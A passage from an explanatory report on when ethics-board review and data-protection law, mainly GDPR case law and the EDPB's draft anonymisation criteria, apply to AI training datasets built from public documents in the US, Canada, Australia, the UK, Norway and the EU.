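| A named complainant in a report open only to approved researchers | Yes | Yes | Board review, unless the team records nothing that identifies the complainant |

It is unclear whether using the inquiry report's details about the patient counts as human subjects research. A board might decide that those details stopped being private on publication and record the project as not human subjects research, or it might classify the project as exempt. The team would avoid full review either way, but the classification matters later because exempt research stays exempt only while it keeps to the terms of the exemption.

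Under 46.104(a), research is also exempt only if everything it does with human subjects falls within the exempt categories. A team that collects published inquiry reports and also interviews the patients described in them cannot use exemption 4 for the interviews, which would need another exemption or a board's approval.

SACHRP read exemption 4 as leaving boards to review only AI research on information that is not public, that the researcher can readily link to a person, and that no other federal privacy regime covers. It expected boards to treat most of this research as minimal risk, which would qualify it for faster review, and thought they would probably waive consent too. SACHRP warned that much AI research complies with the rules without necessarily protecting people adequately, and that researchers were using exemptions not designed for AI.

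SACHRP's concern applies much more to social media posts and medical records than to statutes and standards. People who post online may have little idea who will use what they write, whereas a standards committee publishes its work for strangers to use. But the concern also applies to any case studies of patients or complainants in a collection of official documents.

### What the 2014 proposal would have changed

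In 2014 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, proposed a simpler way for the Common Rule to treat public information. Its report on behavioural and social science research, *Proposed Revisions to the Common Rule*, recommended that research using only publicly available information should not count as human subjects research, even if the information identifies people, as long as those people have no reasonable expectation of privacy. Researchers would not have needed an exemption for such work.

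The Federal Register notice of 2017 lists the Council's report among the sources that guided the revision. The agencies had moved partway towards the same idea in 2015, when they proposed a class of "excluded" activities that would fall outside the rule. They dropped that class from the final version, moving some of the activities to the list of things that are not research and turning others into exemptions. Private information that is publicly available stayed under exemption 4.

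The revision widened the exemption. The older version applied to existing data and documents, but the current one is not limited to these, according to Teachers College's *Common Rule Updates*. A team that intends to add each year's inquiry reports to its dataset as they appear can therefore include future reports in its plan.

The final rule is more permissive than the Council's proposal in one respect. The Council would have taken public information outside the rule only if the people it described had no reasonable expectation of privacy. Exemption 4 has no such condition, so the named patient's information qualifies once it is publicly available, even if the patient expected it to stay private. Under the proposal, that expectation could have kept the research within the rule. The outcome for the engineer on the bridge report is the same under both.

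### How institutions decide

The regulation gives institutions considerable discretion over what "publicly available" means and who applies the term. Some institutions have tried to reduce the number of individual decisions. The National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research organisation, keeps a list of datasets it has already cleared, which researchers can use without asking again. This works well for standard sources that hundreds of economists use, but a new collection of several thousand PDFs is unlikely to be on any such list, so its team will have to make its own case.

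Johns Hopkins University has adopted its own definition of "publicly available", a term missing from the regulation's list of definitions. A written definition is useful because hard cases come up often. Many technical standards are for sale to anyone who will pay several hundred dollars, some government reports are free but require an account, and some archives ask readers to state a research purpose. A board could reasonably treat the standards as publicly available and the archives as closed, and boards could disagree about the reports that require an account. The classification matters only if the documents contain identifiable private information, so the price of a standard that contains none is irrelevant.

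Institutions also differ over who decides whether research is exempt. Teachers College, like the University of Virginia, does not let researchers exempt their own work. The college lists this ban among the new features of exemption 4, but the agencies dropped a 2015 proposal to prescribe how institutions make these decisions, so the ban is better understood as the college's own rule, which its researchers must still follow.

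An exemption does not necessarily end the board's involvement. UAMS's *Revised Common Rule to Bring Welcome Changes to Exempt Status Research Categories* warns researchers at the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences that exempt studies remain subject to some oversight by its board. At such an institution, a team that writes "exempt" in its datasheet when it means "not human subjects research" wrongly implies that its work is subject to that oversight.

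The easiest course for most university teams is to send the board a short description of the documents, with examples of the people who appear in them, and ask for a determination before collection starts. The description should include examples that could complicate the decision, such as the quoted patient. A determination based on "public documents with no information about individuals" is of little use if the inventory shows otherwise.

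### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The 2018 versions of the definitions and exemption 4 were still in force in April 2026, when the Congressional Research Service updated its overview. The changes to the assurance form that OHRP announced in 2025 did not alter the test for whether research involves human subjects.

A larger change may be coming. The *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026), from the Association of Public and Land-grant Universities, lists a planned HHS proposal titled "Human Research Protections: Exemptions and Clarifying Provisions Related to Institutional Review Board Oversight". The agenda covers actions that federal agencies expect to take within the next 12 months. The government posted it online on 3 July 2026, according to LeadingAge's *Federal Register Publication of the 2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda*.

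*Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026), a newsletter article strongly critical of the plan, quoted HHS as writing that the current framework "no longer reflects the realities of modern research". HHS also wrote that it wanted to reduce the burden on researchers and boards and concentrate protection on high-risk activities. Gill was mainly concerned about consent and pressure on vulnerable people, neither of which arises for a collection of statutes.

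HHS had not published the proposal when Gill wrote in September. In late October it was also missing from *Executive Order Review Search Results*, the government's list of 173 rules then awaiting White House review. Significant rules normally go through that review before publication. The proposal's title mentions exemptions, so exemption 4 could change, but nobody outside the government can yet tell how. Given HHS's stated aims, a new duty to review public documents seems unlikely. Once published, the proposal would still have to go through public comment before it became law, and the last revision took more than five years from the first call for comments to the final rule.

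## How ethics boards in other countries decide

Boards in Canada and Australia, like those in the United States, excuse most work on published documents from review because the information is already public. A major British funder and the European Commission also consider whether the documents contain personal data, so a project that needs no review in Canada may need a check in Britain. Most of these rules apply to researchers through their university or funder, so a team should first list its members' employers and the project's funders.

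### Canada

In Canada, *TCPS 2* (Panel on Research Ethics, 2022), the joint policy of the three federal research funding agencies, requires an ethics board to review research involving living human participants. Participants are people whose data or responses are relevant to answering the research question. An engineer's name on a report about bridge corrosion is rarely relevant to a dataset team's research question, so the engineer is probably not a participant.

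Even when a project does use information about people, Article 2.2 exempts it from review if it relies exclusively on information of either of these kinds:

- information "publicly available through a mechanism set out by legislation or regulation" and protected by law
- information in the public domain, if the people it refers to have "no reasonable expectation of privacy"

Information available through a legal mechanism includes court judgments, registers of deaths and public archives. The exemption can apply even though people may well have hoped to keep such information private, because it relies on a custodian, such as an access-to-information officer, to protect their privacy. An archive that restricts access under privacy law can also qualify, though a US board would probably not treat it as publicly available.

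The public-domain exemption is more useful to dataset teams. The Panel's examples include "official publications of private or public institutions", which covers most government reports and company policies. Such publications may identify people. The exemption is close to what the National Research Council proposed for the United States in 2014.

The word "exclusively" limits both exemptions. A team needs review if it also interviews the people in its documents or links sources in a way that could identify somebody new. For example, linking the accident report to the plant's annual reports identifies an injured inspector.

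Article 2.3 covers the observation of people in public places and rarely matters for documents. Article 2.4 exempts secondary use of anonymous information, as long as linking, recording or publishing it does not make anyone identifiable. The policy distinguishes anonymous information from anonymised information, so a team that removes the names from complaint letters cannot rely on Article 2.4.

A researcher who is unsure whether the policy applies must ask the board, which makes the final decision on exemptions. In clear cases, researchers can usually proceed without asking. For example, Humber, a college in Toronto, tells its researchers they need not apply to the board to study political debates.

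### Australia

The National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC) is the main public funder of medical research in Australia, and it funds only researchers who comply with its *National Statement on Ethical Conduct in Human Research*. The 2025 edition of the statement replaced the 2023 edition on 23 June 2026.

The statement excludes "research using public data" from human research. Its examples of public data are information that someone has published and information that entered the public domain with the consent of the person concerned. A collection of statutes, standards and government reports therefore needs neither ethics review nor an exemption from it.

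Research that does count as human research can still be exempt if it carries a lower risk and meets one of four conditions. Two of these could apply to documents:

- Somebody removed all personal identifiers before the researchers received the information, and the researchers agree to protect it against re-identification.
- The research uses only information that is publicly available through a legal mechanism and protected by law, such as coroners' investigations.

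Researchers who rely on the removal of identifiers must also agree that sharing the data will not increase the risk of re-identification, which is hard to promise if they intend to let anyone download the dataset.

Research that uses personal information without consent also cannot be exempt from ethics review, because only an ethics review body can waive consent. This rule is hard to reconcile with the exemption for coroners' investigations, since a coroner's findings often name living witnesses who never agreed to take part in research. Published findings are probably best treated as public data that anyone can use without an exemption, but an institution could reasonably disagree. NHMRC is now reviewing the definition of human research and the exemptions, and has announced a public consultation for later in 2026.

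The institution, not the researcher, decides whether research is exempt, and it must keep a record of each exemption. A researcher without an institution must ask an ethics review body. At Edith Cowan University (2025), researchers complete a screening questionnaire, and those whose answers indicate an exemption still submit a short application.

Some boards are stricter than the national guidelines. AH&MRC, an Aboriginal health organisation in New South Wales, rules out exemptions for any research involving Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Peoples (*AHMRC Ethics Committee Position on Risk and Review Requirements*, 2025). A team that plans to include reports on Aboriginal health in its dataset should ask early whether AH&MRC's ethics committee has to review the project.

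### The United Kingdom

Britain has no general national code for research of this kind, so funders and universities set the rules. Under the Economic and Social Research Council's *Ethics reviews* guidance, last updated in May 2025, all research the council funds "should benefit from appropriate ethics review". The researcher decides which type of review the project needs, the ethics board checks that choice, and the university must not let the work go ahead without the right review.

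ESRC also expects all data collection and analysis involving human participants or personal data to receive a light-touch or full review before the research starts. Light-touch review is for projects with minimal risk, and a board can delegate it to a subcommittee. Reanalysing existing data does not guarantee a light-touch review. In an earlier version of its framework, ESRC explained that reusing some datasets is relatively uncontroversial, but that novel uses, and especially linking datasets, raise ethical issues.

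Because this test depends on whether the data are personal, a British team with ESRC funding should get at least a light-touch review before it collects the bridge report. Boards in the United States, Canada and Australia would have no reason to review the same project.

University policies vary even more. The University of Oxford's *Research Ethics Policy* (2026) does not apply to "purely documentary research" on sources already in the public domain, and lists such work among activities that are not research. Its examples are historical, literary and theoretical research, so it is unclear whether the exclusion also covers building a training set. Buckinghamshire New University (2024), by contrast, extends its policy to research without human participants that may raise ethical concerns, including research that uses texts.

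An Oxford team with an ESRC grant has to consider both the university's policy and the ESRC's. If its documents contain personal data, it should ask for a light-touch review even if the university does not require one.

### EU-funded projects

Applicants for European Union research grants complete a table of yes-or-no questions about ethics, regardless of their national rules. The instructions are in the European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021), which was still the reference text in April 2026, according to the University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026).

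The table has separate parts for human participants, personal data and artificial intelligence, and a team cannot answer "no" in any of them merely because a document is public. One question is whether the project will further process previously collected personal data, including data from existing sources. A team that answers "yes" must describe the source, show that it needs all the data it will process, explain why it will not anonymise them, and be able to confirm that it has a lawful basis for the processing.

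The part on AI covers the development, deployment or use of AI-based systems. A team that trains a model on statutes that name nobody can answer "no" on personal data but must answer "yes" on AI. It must then describe the ethical risks and how it will avoid bias in the input data. Read literally, the AI question also covers a team that only runs a name detector over its documents.

Applicants fill in the table, but the Commission and independent experts check their answers against the whole proposal. The experts can clear the project, clear it with conditions, or refer it for a fuller assessment if the issues are serious or complex. A project that still fails after a second assessment gets no funding. The self-assessment becomes part of the grant agreement, and the Commission can audit it later. Wrongly answering "no" to the question about personal data is therefore more serious here than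 in a datasheet.

Some applicants have no suitable ethics board in their own country. *Research ethics in Horizon Europe*, a page for researchers at the Technical University of Denmark, explains that the Danish committee system deals mainly with health research, while the EU takes a much broader view of ethics.

### Norway and the internet researchers' guidelines

Norway's national research ethics committee for the social sciences and humanities (NESH) gives advice, but researchers are personally responsible for their decisions. They can ask the committee about a particular project. NESH's *A Guide to Internet Research Ethics* (2019) contains no rules or checklists.

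NESH's main test is whether people had a "reasonable expectation of publicity", meaning they understood that their words were public and that others might use them for new purposes. This is stricter than the Canadian test in one respect, because someone who writes a blog for a few friends without thinking about other readers may have no reasonable expectation of privacy and still not expect publicity. The National Library of Norway's *Research Ethics* applies NESH's test to the library's web archive and mentions blogs and discussion forums, where writers may have expected a small, almost private readership.

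Researchers also consider how sensitive the information is, how vulnerable the people are, and whether the researchers interact with them. As a rule, they may freely use what edited media report. NESH also lists research on private businesses and organisations among the exceptions to its consent rule, which supports using company privacy policies without consent. Technical access settings do not determine whether a text is public. NESH would let a researcher treat a "private" Facebook group with thousands of members as public, whereas Canadian policy requires ethics board review for research on restricted-membership groups.

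The Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR), an international scholarly society, takes a similar approach in guidelines that it issued in 2002 and revised in 2012 and 2020. The guidelines have no legal force and consist largely of questions for researchers to work through from design to publication. Even after a board has ended its review because it found no human participants, a researcher who follows the guidelines would still consider whether the new use would surprise the people who wrote the documents or could harm them. Critics have objected that such guidance is too vague to settle hard cases, but the questions take only a few minutes to answer for technical standards and statutes.

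AoIR and NESH influenced each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently. NESH's 2001 guidelines played a significant role in developing AoIR's, according to *Norwegian guidelines for online research available in English*, a message on AoIR's mailing list. NESH in turn thanks AoIR for its inspiration.

AoIR's advice can become binding if a university adopts it. Oxford cites the association in its rule on internet research. The rule requires researchers to assess people's reasonable expectations of privacy, justify direct quotations and, by default, anonymise, paraphrase or aggregate what they use. Paraphrased letters are of little use for most training purposes, so if the rule applied to a dataset of letters from members of the public, the team would have to justify reproducing them in full.

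### Two documents under each rule

The differences are easiest to see when a team wants to use two documents from the same ministry's website in a training set without contacting anyone. One is a white paper on disability benefits, with a foreword signed by the minister and no other names. The other is a private individual's response to the public consultation on the same policy, in which she describes her illness, argues against the proposed changes and signs her name. The ministry had told respondents that it would publish their responses.

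| Rule | White paper | Signed response | May the researcher decide alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | No review | Probably no review, because she expected publication | In clear cases, but the board has the final say |
| Australia | Not human research | Not human research, if publication alone makes it public data | Not on exemptions |
| UK: ESRC funding | Light-touch review, because it names the minister | Light-touch or full review | No, the board checks the researcher's choice |
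| UK: Oxford policy | Outside the policy, if the work is purely documentary | The same, but the rule on internet research may apply | Only if the policy clearly does not apply |
| Norway | Free to use | The researcher weighs expected publicity against the sensitivity of her illness | Yes |
| EU funding | "Yes" on personal data and AI | "Yes" on both, and on health data | No, the Commission checks the answers |

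A US board would probably find no human subject in either document. The white paper names a minister, so it falls within the remit of ESRC and the Commission, but both seem very unlikely to object to its use.

The signed response is harder to judge because the rules depend on different facts about it. In Canada and Norway, it matters a great deal that the author knew the ministry would publish her words. Under the ESRC and EU rules, she is identifiable whether or not she knew, so her knowledge affects only how much risk the reviewers see. If the ministry had published her response without warning, a Canadian board would probably want to review the project, but under the Australian definition, read literally, the response would still be public data.

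An Australian institution that rejected the literal reading would have to send the project for review, because it cannot exempt research that uses personal information without consent. One Australian university could therefore require a review of a project that another would allow without oversight.

Suppose the author also describes the illness of her adult son, who never agreed to publication. The Canadian exemption depends on the expectations of everyone the information refers to, including the son. NESH likewise tells researchers to consider the consequences for people a project involves only indirectly. Some responses in a collection of several thousand consultation responses will almost certainly contain details like these. The team could keep only the responses from companies and associations, or ask a board separately about those from individuals.

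A project with members in several countries may not need a separate review in each. Under the Australian statement, researchers who join a project overseas should notify their institution, which can accept the decision of a foreign ethics board.

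## Whether data-protection law applies to the documents

Some funders ask whether a project's documents contain personal data so they can choose the right kind of ethics review. Whether the GDPR applies also depends on this. Information is personal data, whether or not it is public, if it relates to a living person and someone can identify that person. Otherwise it is non-personal, and the GDPR does not require a team to have a legal ground, a privacy notice or a DPIA to collect, copy and publish it.

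The Data Act, a 2023 EU regulation on access to data, defines non-personal data only as data other than personal data. To treat a document as non-personal, even one on official letterhead, a team therefore has to show that it contains nothing that relates to a person, or that nobody could realistically work out who the person is.

The GDPR applies to teams established in the EU, wherever the people in the documents live. It applies to a team elsewhere only if the team offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. A laboratory in Ohio that trains its own model on German technical reports probably does neither, even if the reports name German engineers.

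### When information relates to a person

The Court of Justice explained this condition in Nowak (2017). Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant, failed a professional exam and asked the accountancy institute for his script. The institute refused, and the Irish data protection regulator agreed that a script was not personal data. The Court disagreed, holding that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. Nowak's answers were linked to him in all three ways, because they showed what he knew, the institute used them to judge him, and the result could affect his career. The examiner's comments related to both Nowak and the examiner.

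Information relates to a person if it is linked to them by its content, purpose or effect, and one of these links is enough. In its draft guidelines on anonymisation, the EDPB gives the examples of a medical record, which relates to the patient by its content, and the value of a house, which relates to the owner by its purpose if a tax office uses it to set the owner's tax bill. Taxi locations collected to plan routes relate to the drivers by their effect, because they also show when each driver takes a break. An effect counts only if there is a "concrete possibility" that someone could treat the person differently as a result.

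That requirement excludes most official text. A tax statute affects millions of people, but copying it into a dataset gives nobody a reason to treat one taxpayer differently from another. A report on contaminated soil at a numbered plot of land is harder to classify. It relates to the owner when an environmental agency holds it and may order the owner to clean up the plot. A team that only wants examples of technical prose doesn't intend to use the report to make decisions about the owner, but it may pass the report to someone who does, such as a bank considering a mortgage. The team therefore can't safely treat the report as non-personal if the owner is a living individual. It usually can if the owner is a company, because the GDPR does not protect companies.

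The Court of Justice held in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (EDPS v SRB, 2025) that opinions need less analysis. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had invited shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte without the commenters' names, and some participants complained that nobody had told them.

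The General Court, a lower EU court, had held that the supervisor needed to examine the content, purpose or effect of the comments before concluding that they related to their authors. The Court of Justice held that this was unnecessary. According to a summary by the IDPC, Malta's data protection authority, the Court reasoned that an opinion expresses a person's thinking and is therefore necessarily closely linked to that person. The comments therefore related to the people who wrote them, even though their subject was a bank's valuation.

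It is unclear how far this extends to technical and official writing. An engineer's recommendation to close a bridge is plausibly an opinion, but a table of steel thicknesses is not. A statute or company policy states an institution's position, which its drafters may not share. The judgment therefore does not make every text personal data about its writer, but a collection of signed essays or consultation responses relates to its authors throughout, not only where their names appear.

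### When someone can identify the person

According to the EDPB, identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. A name usually does this, but a description can too. On a street where many people wear black suits and many are walking dogs, "the person in a black suit who is walking a dog" may fit only one person.

The harder issue is how much outside help to assume in identifying a person. In Breyer (2016), a German politician objected to federal websites storing their visitors' IP addresses. The websites could not tell who was behind an address, but the visitors' internet providers could. The Court of Justice held that the addresses were personal data for the websites if the law gave the websites a way to obtain the missing information, for example through the authorities after a cyberattack. The addresses would not be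 personal data for the websites if the law prohibited identification, or if identification took a disproportionate amount of time, money and work.

Likewise, if anyone can look up the plot's owner in a public land register, the owner is identifiable from the soil report even though it names nobody.

OC v Commission (Court of Justice, *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber) of 7 March 2024*) is the most useful of these cases for dataset teams because it concerned a published document that did not name the person it described. In 2020 OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, published a press release accusing an unnamed Greek scientist of fraud. OLAF described her as young and promising, gave her sex, the agency that funded her and the approximate size of her grant, and mentioned that her father worked at the same university. A German journalist worked out who she was.

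The General Court had dismissed her claim because it thought a reader could not identify her by means reasonably likely to be used. She appealed, arguing that it had wrongly considered only an average reader with no additional information. The Court of Justice set the judgment aside. According to eucrim, a journal on EU criminal law, it found that the General Court had been wrong to treat her as unidentifiable. The EDPB concludes that a publisher must consider who its readers are. OLAF wrote the release for journalists, including investigative journalists with better research skills than most people, so their skills had to be considered. In October 2025 the General Court awarded the scientist €50,000 for distress and damage to her reputation, according to LexisNexis' *CJEU clarifies indirect identifiability* (2025).

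The unnamed inspector in the accident report is identifiable in the same way, through the plant's annual reports.

In EDPS v SRB, the Court also held that the same information can be personal data for one organisation and not for another. The comments Deloitte received were pseudonymised, meaning that each carried a random code and only the board held the records linking codes to authors. The Court rejected the supervisor's argument that pseudonymised data always remain personal data, holding that they are not necessarily personal data "in all cases and for every person" (quoted in A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies concept of personal data for a transfer of pseudonymised data*). The comments may not be personal data for a recipient that has no means reasonably likely to be used to identify their authors.

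This did little to help the board. According to Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court assessed the board's duty to tell participants about recipients from the board's viewpoint at the time of collection. The comments were personal data for the board at that time, so it had to name Deloitte as a recipient, whether or not Deloitte could identify the participants.

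Both OC and EDPS v SRB arose under the separate regulation that covers EU institutions. Its definition of personal data is the same as the GDPR's, and the Court interprets the two together.

### How the draft guidelines test for anonymity

The EDPB adopted its draft on anonymisation on 7 July 2026 and opened it to comments, so the details may change. The draft updates a 2014 opinion by the EDPB's predecessor. A controller that has found a dataset anonymous under the older opinion does not have to repeat the assessment, although the EDPB recommends checking from time to time.

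Under the draft, data can be anonymous even if identification is possible in theory, as long as the likelihood of it is "insignificant". That likelihood depends on who holds the data. The holder considers how detailed the data are, who can access them, what other information is available, what it would cost to obtain, and current and foreseeable technology. People who might try to identify someone include neighbours, colleagues, journalists and criminals, though not all of them matter in every case.

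The EDPB advises against arguing that a dataset is anonymous because nobody would want to identify the people concerned. Motives are hard to prove and can change, and people sometimes identify others by accident. A legal prohibition on identifying people generally does count in favour of treating the data as anonymous, unless there is evidence of a concrete risk that people will ignore it. A contractual ban, such as a licence that forbids users to re-identify anyone, is weaker. It can support technical safeguards, but it does not make a dataset anonymous by itself.

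A team also can't always rely on its own inability to identify someone. Under the draft, if the team is reasonably likely to pass data to someone else and can't rule out that the recipient has realistic means of identifying people, the data are personal for the transfer and indirectly personal for the team as well. A team that publishes a dataset for anyone to download intends to pass it on, so it has to consider everyone who might realistically download it. The relative test is therefore much less helpful for a public dataset than for excerpts that a hospital sends to one research institute.

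If a team hires a firm to label documents on its instructions, the firm must judge from the team's perspective whether they are personal data. Documents that are personal data for the team are therefore personal data for the firm, even if the firm itself cannot identify anyone in them.

A dataset with names or contact details in it is plainly not anonymous, so the analysis can stop there. For documents without such details, the EDPB proposes three criteria:

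- **No Record Isolation**: the data contain no unique combination of attributes that relates to a single individual.
- **No Linkage**: nobody can connect a record with other data about the same individual.
- **No Inference**: nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual from the data.

If the data meet all three criteria, the team can safely treat them as anonymous. If they fail one, they may still be anonymous, but the team has to check whether the failure would let someone single out a person.

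The third criterion needs the most explanation. A conclusion is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if using it could affect that person's rights or interests, and if it depends on the data rather than on general knowledge. The EDPB gives the example of a company that reports paying its engineers €550,000 in total. An internal report adds that there are six engineers, and that five of them make up a team with a salary bill of €480,000. Anyone who has both reports can work out what the sixth engineer earns:

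€550,000 − €480,000 = €70,000

Neither report gives an individual salary. If the internal report is secret, only people with access to it can do the subtraction, but if it is public, the EDPB assumes that everyone can. Government reports contain many tables like these, and a name detector will not flag them. A table that records one case of a rare disease in a small town may reveal a patient's diagnosis to the neighbours.

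The EDPB suggests testing whether a conclusion depends on a particular person's data by removing that person's records and seeing whether the conclusion still holds. Suppose that in a collection of 10,000 anonymised tenancy decisions, tenants more than six months in arrears nearly always lose. A landlord may conclude that a certain tenant would lose too, but would reach the same conclusion if that tenant's case were not in the collection. The inference comes from the general pattern, so it does not make the collection personal data about that tenant.

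The criteria suit tables better than prose. If a table holds only an age band, a sex and a region for each person, many people may share the same entries. Two people almost never write the same letter, so a collection of letters without names will usually fail No Record Isolation. That alone does not make the collection personal data. A letter about a pothole that contains nothing about its writer may be unique and still give nobody a way to find the writer.

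Linkage is a bigger problem if the originals are online. Suppose a team deletes the names from a set of consultation responses, but the ministry's website still shows the signed versions. Anyone can find a respondent's name by pasting a sentence from the dataset into a search engine, so the respondents are identifiable. The whole text of each response also relates to the respondent, because it expresses their opinions. Removing the names is still worthwhile because it makes casual discovery less likely, but the team can't describe the result as anonymous.

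The draft lets a team apply the criteria in two ways. The team can consider whether each likely recipient could identify somebody, which follows the legal test closely but may miss a recipient with unexpected knowledge. Or it can treat the data as personal if anyone at all could identify somebody. The second approach is simpler but may classify some anonymous data as personal. Using it does not change the legal test, so another party can't use that classification to prove that the team broke the law. For documents the team intends to publish, the two approaches will often give the same answer.

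A dataset is anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for every person in it. If someone can identify even one person, and can tell which result is correct, the dataset is not anonymous. A team should therefore keep any documents that name people separate from the rest. To support its rule on mixed datasets, the EDPB cites by analogy Meta v Bundeskartellamt (2023), in which the Court of Justice took the same approach to sensitive and ordinary personal data that an organisation collects together and cannot separate.

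An assessment can also go out of date, because data that become identifiable become personal data again. The EDPB expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of finding and combining public information, which matters for old reports about unnamed people. Finding the inspector's name once meant knowing that the annual reports existed and reading through them, but an AI agent can now search thousands of documents for such connections. A team should therefore be slow to treat people as unidentifiable because of the effort needed to find their names.

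### Five common kinds of document

A general **statute** is the easiest case, because its provisions apply to classes of people and relate to no one in particular. If the minister who signed the statute is alive, the signature is personal data. Once the team removes the signature, the rest is non-personal even though anyone can look up who signed, because provisions on drainage or income tax are not information about the minister. An act that grants a pension to a named living person is different, because its content is about that person.

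A **company policy** relates mainly to the company, and the GDPR does not protect a company's name or contact details. A general address such as "privacy@" followed by the company's domain is therefore usually non-personal, but the name or individual email address of the company's data protection officer is personal data. If the business is one person trading under their own name, its contact details are also personal data. If the policy mentions only "our data protection officer", that is probably non-personal because it describes the post, whoever holds it, though a reader could find out who that is. In an inquiry report, however, "the data protection officer ignored two warnings" is clearly about the individual.

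A report with named authors contains personal data, and so do its acknowledgements and reference list if the people in them are alive. Removing the names from the bridge report probably leaves the corrosion measurements outside the GDPR, because they describe steel. The engineer's recommendations are less certain to fall outside it after EDPS v SRB, because they may count as opinions and the signed original is easy to find. A cautious team would treat the report as containing low-risk personal data. This problem hardly arises for a report published in an institution's name with no individual authors.

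A **corporate filing that names directors** also contains personal data. The Court's decision on the Czech ministry's contracts, case C-710/23, concerned people who sign for companies, but its reasoning applies equally to directors. In an earlier case, Manni (2017), an Italian businessman wanted a company register to stop showing his connection with a company that had gone bankrupt. The Court treated the entry as personal data even though the law required its publication and it concerned his professional role, but held that he had no general right to have it removed. A filing can therefore fall under the GDPR without the director being able to stop its use. The company's turnover and assets are normally non-personal, but a director's pay is personal data.

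A **court judgment** may name the parties, witnesses, lawyers and judges. Many courts replace the names of private individuals with initials, which does not necessarily make the judgment anonymous. In OC v Commission, for example, the scientist appears as "OC", but the judgment gives her field of research, the title of her project, the number of the grant agreement and the name of the university. By the standard the Court applied to OLAF's press release, the judgment contains personal data about her. It also names the judges and her lawyer. A team that collects judgments should generally assume that the GDPR applies and plan for it, because proving that thousands of detailed accounts of people's disputes are anonymous would be harder than complying.

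### The attempt to narrow the definition

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Under the proposal, information would not have been personal data for an organisation that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if another organisation could. It also would not have become personal data for that organisation merely because a later recipient might be able to identify the person.

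The rule on later recipients would have mattered most for published datasets. Suppose a ministry publishes patients' letters with their names removed, and a team copies them into a dataset. The team can't identify the patients, but a neighbour who downloads the dataset might recognise one of them from the details of an illness. Under the EDPB's reading of current law, this can make the letters personal data for the team. Under the proposal, the possibility that the neighbour could recognise a patient would not by itself have made them personal data for the team.

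Supporters wanted the change because it would give organisations clearer limits on their duties. D9+ business federations (2026), writing for employers in eleven countries, warned that dropping the revised definition could undermine some of the package's most important simplifications. Truth on the Market argued that data protection authorities had interpreted the GDPR so broadly that it had become a "law of everything", and that they would interpret new exemptions narrowly unless the institutions changed. Supporters could also point out that the Court had accepted a relative test only two months before the proposal.

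The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the change in a joint opinion. According to the EDPB's February 2026 announcement, *Digital Omnibus*, they argued that the new definition would go beyond the Court's case law and significantly narrow the concept of personal data. They also objected to letting the Commission decide, through secondary legislation, when pseudonymised data stop being personal. This would have allowed it to change the scope of the whole law without going back to Parliament.

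The regulators have the better argument on the case law. The opposing argument follows EDPS v SRB fairly closely on organisations that can't identify anyone, but not on later recipients. The EDPB cites the same judgment for the rule that data become indirectly personal for an organisation that passes them to someone able to identify the people. The case law doesn't settle whether this rule is a good one. The rule puts a small team that publishes harmless letters in a difficult position, because the team can't know what every reader knows.

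The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, abandoned the new definition early. A draft of 20 February 2026 omitted it, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. France and Poland welcomed the omission in the Council's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), a collection of member states' comments, though Poland remained open to dealing with the problem another way. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, also welcomed it in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). By April a majority of delegations wanted to keep the old definition, according to a Council note. The member states worked instead on a separate article about pseudonymisation.

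The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation. Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, but the German objections described there concern cookies.

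The European Parliament had not agreed its own position by then. Rudl expected it to do so in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions can begin only once it has. The narrower definition could still return through Parliament. *Ranking*, published in October 2026 by the privacy campaign group noyb, analysed more than 1,000 amendments from members of Parliament and found that some would limit the GDPR's scope. noyb also wrote that member states had largely agreed to the Commission's loopholes, but the Council's position on the definition of personal data shows the opposite. Until an agreed text takes effect, a team has to apply the existing definition as the Court interprets it.

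### Countries where publication makes a difference

Several laws outside Europe either exclude public information or remove the need for consent to use it. These laws may define "public" differently.

The California Consumer Privacy Act excludes publicly available information from its definition of personal information. Publicly available information includes information lawfully made available from government records, and information that a business reasonably believes the person or widely distributed media have lawfully made available to the general public. The Act therefore does not cover an engineer's name in a state agency's report. In California, the claim that the privacy law did not apply because the text was public can be correct.

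PIPEDA, Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, has a narrower exception for public information. Publicly available information about a person remains personal information, but an organisation may collect, use and disclose it without consent if it belongs to one of the types listed in a regulation. These include professional directories, public registers, court records and publications. For a publication, the person must have provided the information. For directories, registers and court records, the new use must relate directly to the reason the information appears there, which is hard to argue for model training. In 2021 the federal privacy commissioner and three provincial counterparts rejected facial recognition company Clearview AI's argument that photographs it had scraped from public websites were "publicly available" in this sense.

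In Singapore, the Personal Data Protection Act lets organisations collect, use and disclose publicly available personal data without consent. The data must be generally available to the public when the organisation collects them, but the regulator's guidance allows continued use if they later stop being public. The organisation must still meet its other duties under the Act, such as protecting the data and using them only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate.

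India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 does not apply to personal data that the person concerned has made public, or that someone else has made public under a legal obligation. This exclusion covers a director's name in a filing that company law requires, but not the director's illness if a newspaper reveals it, even if many people have read about it. Under the timetable that the Indian government set in November 2025, the Act's main duties take effect in May 2027.

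The differences appear in two of the documents from earlier examples, the bridge report with the engineer's name on it and an official inquiry report that names a patient:

| Law | Engineer's name | Patient's name and illness |
|---|---|---|
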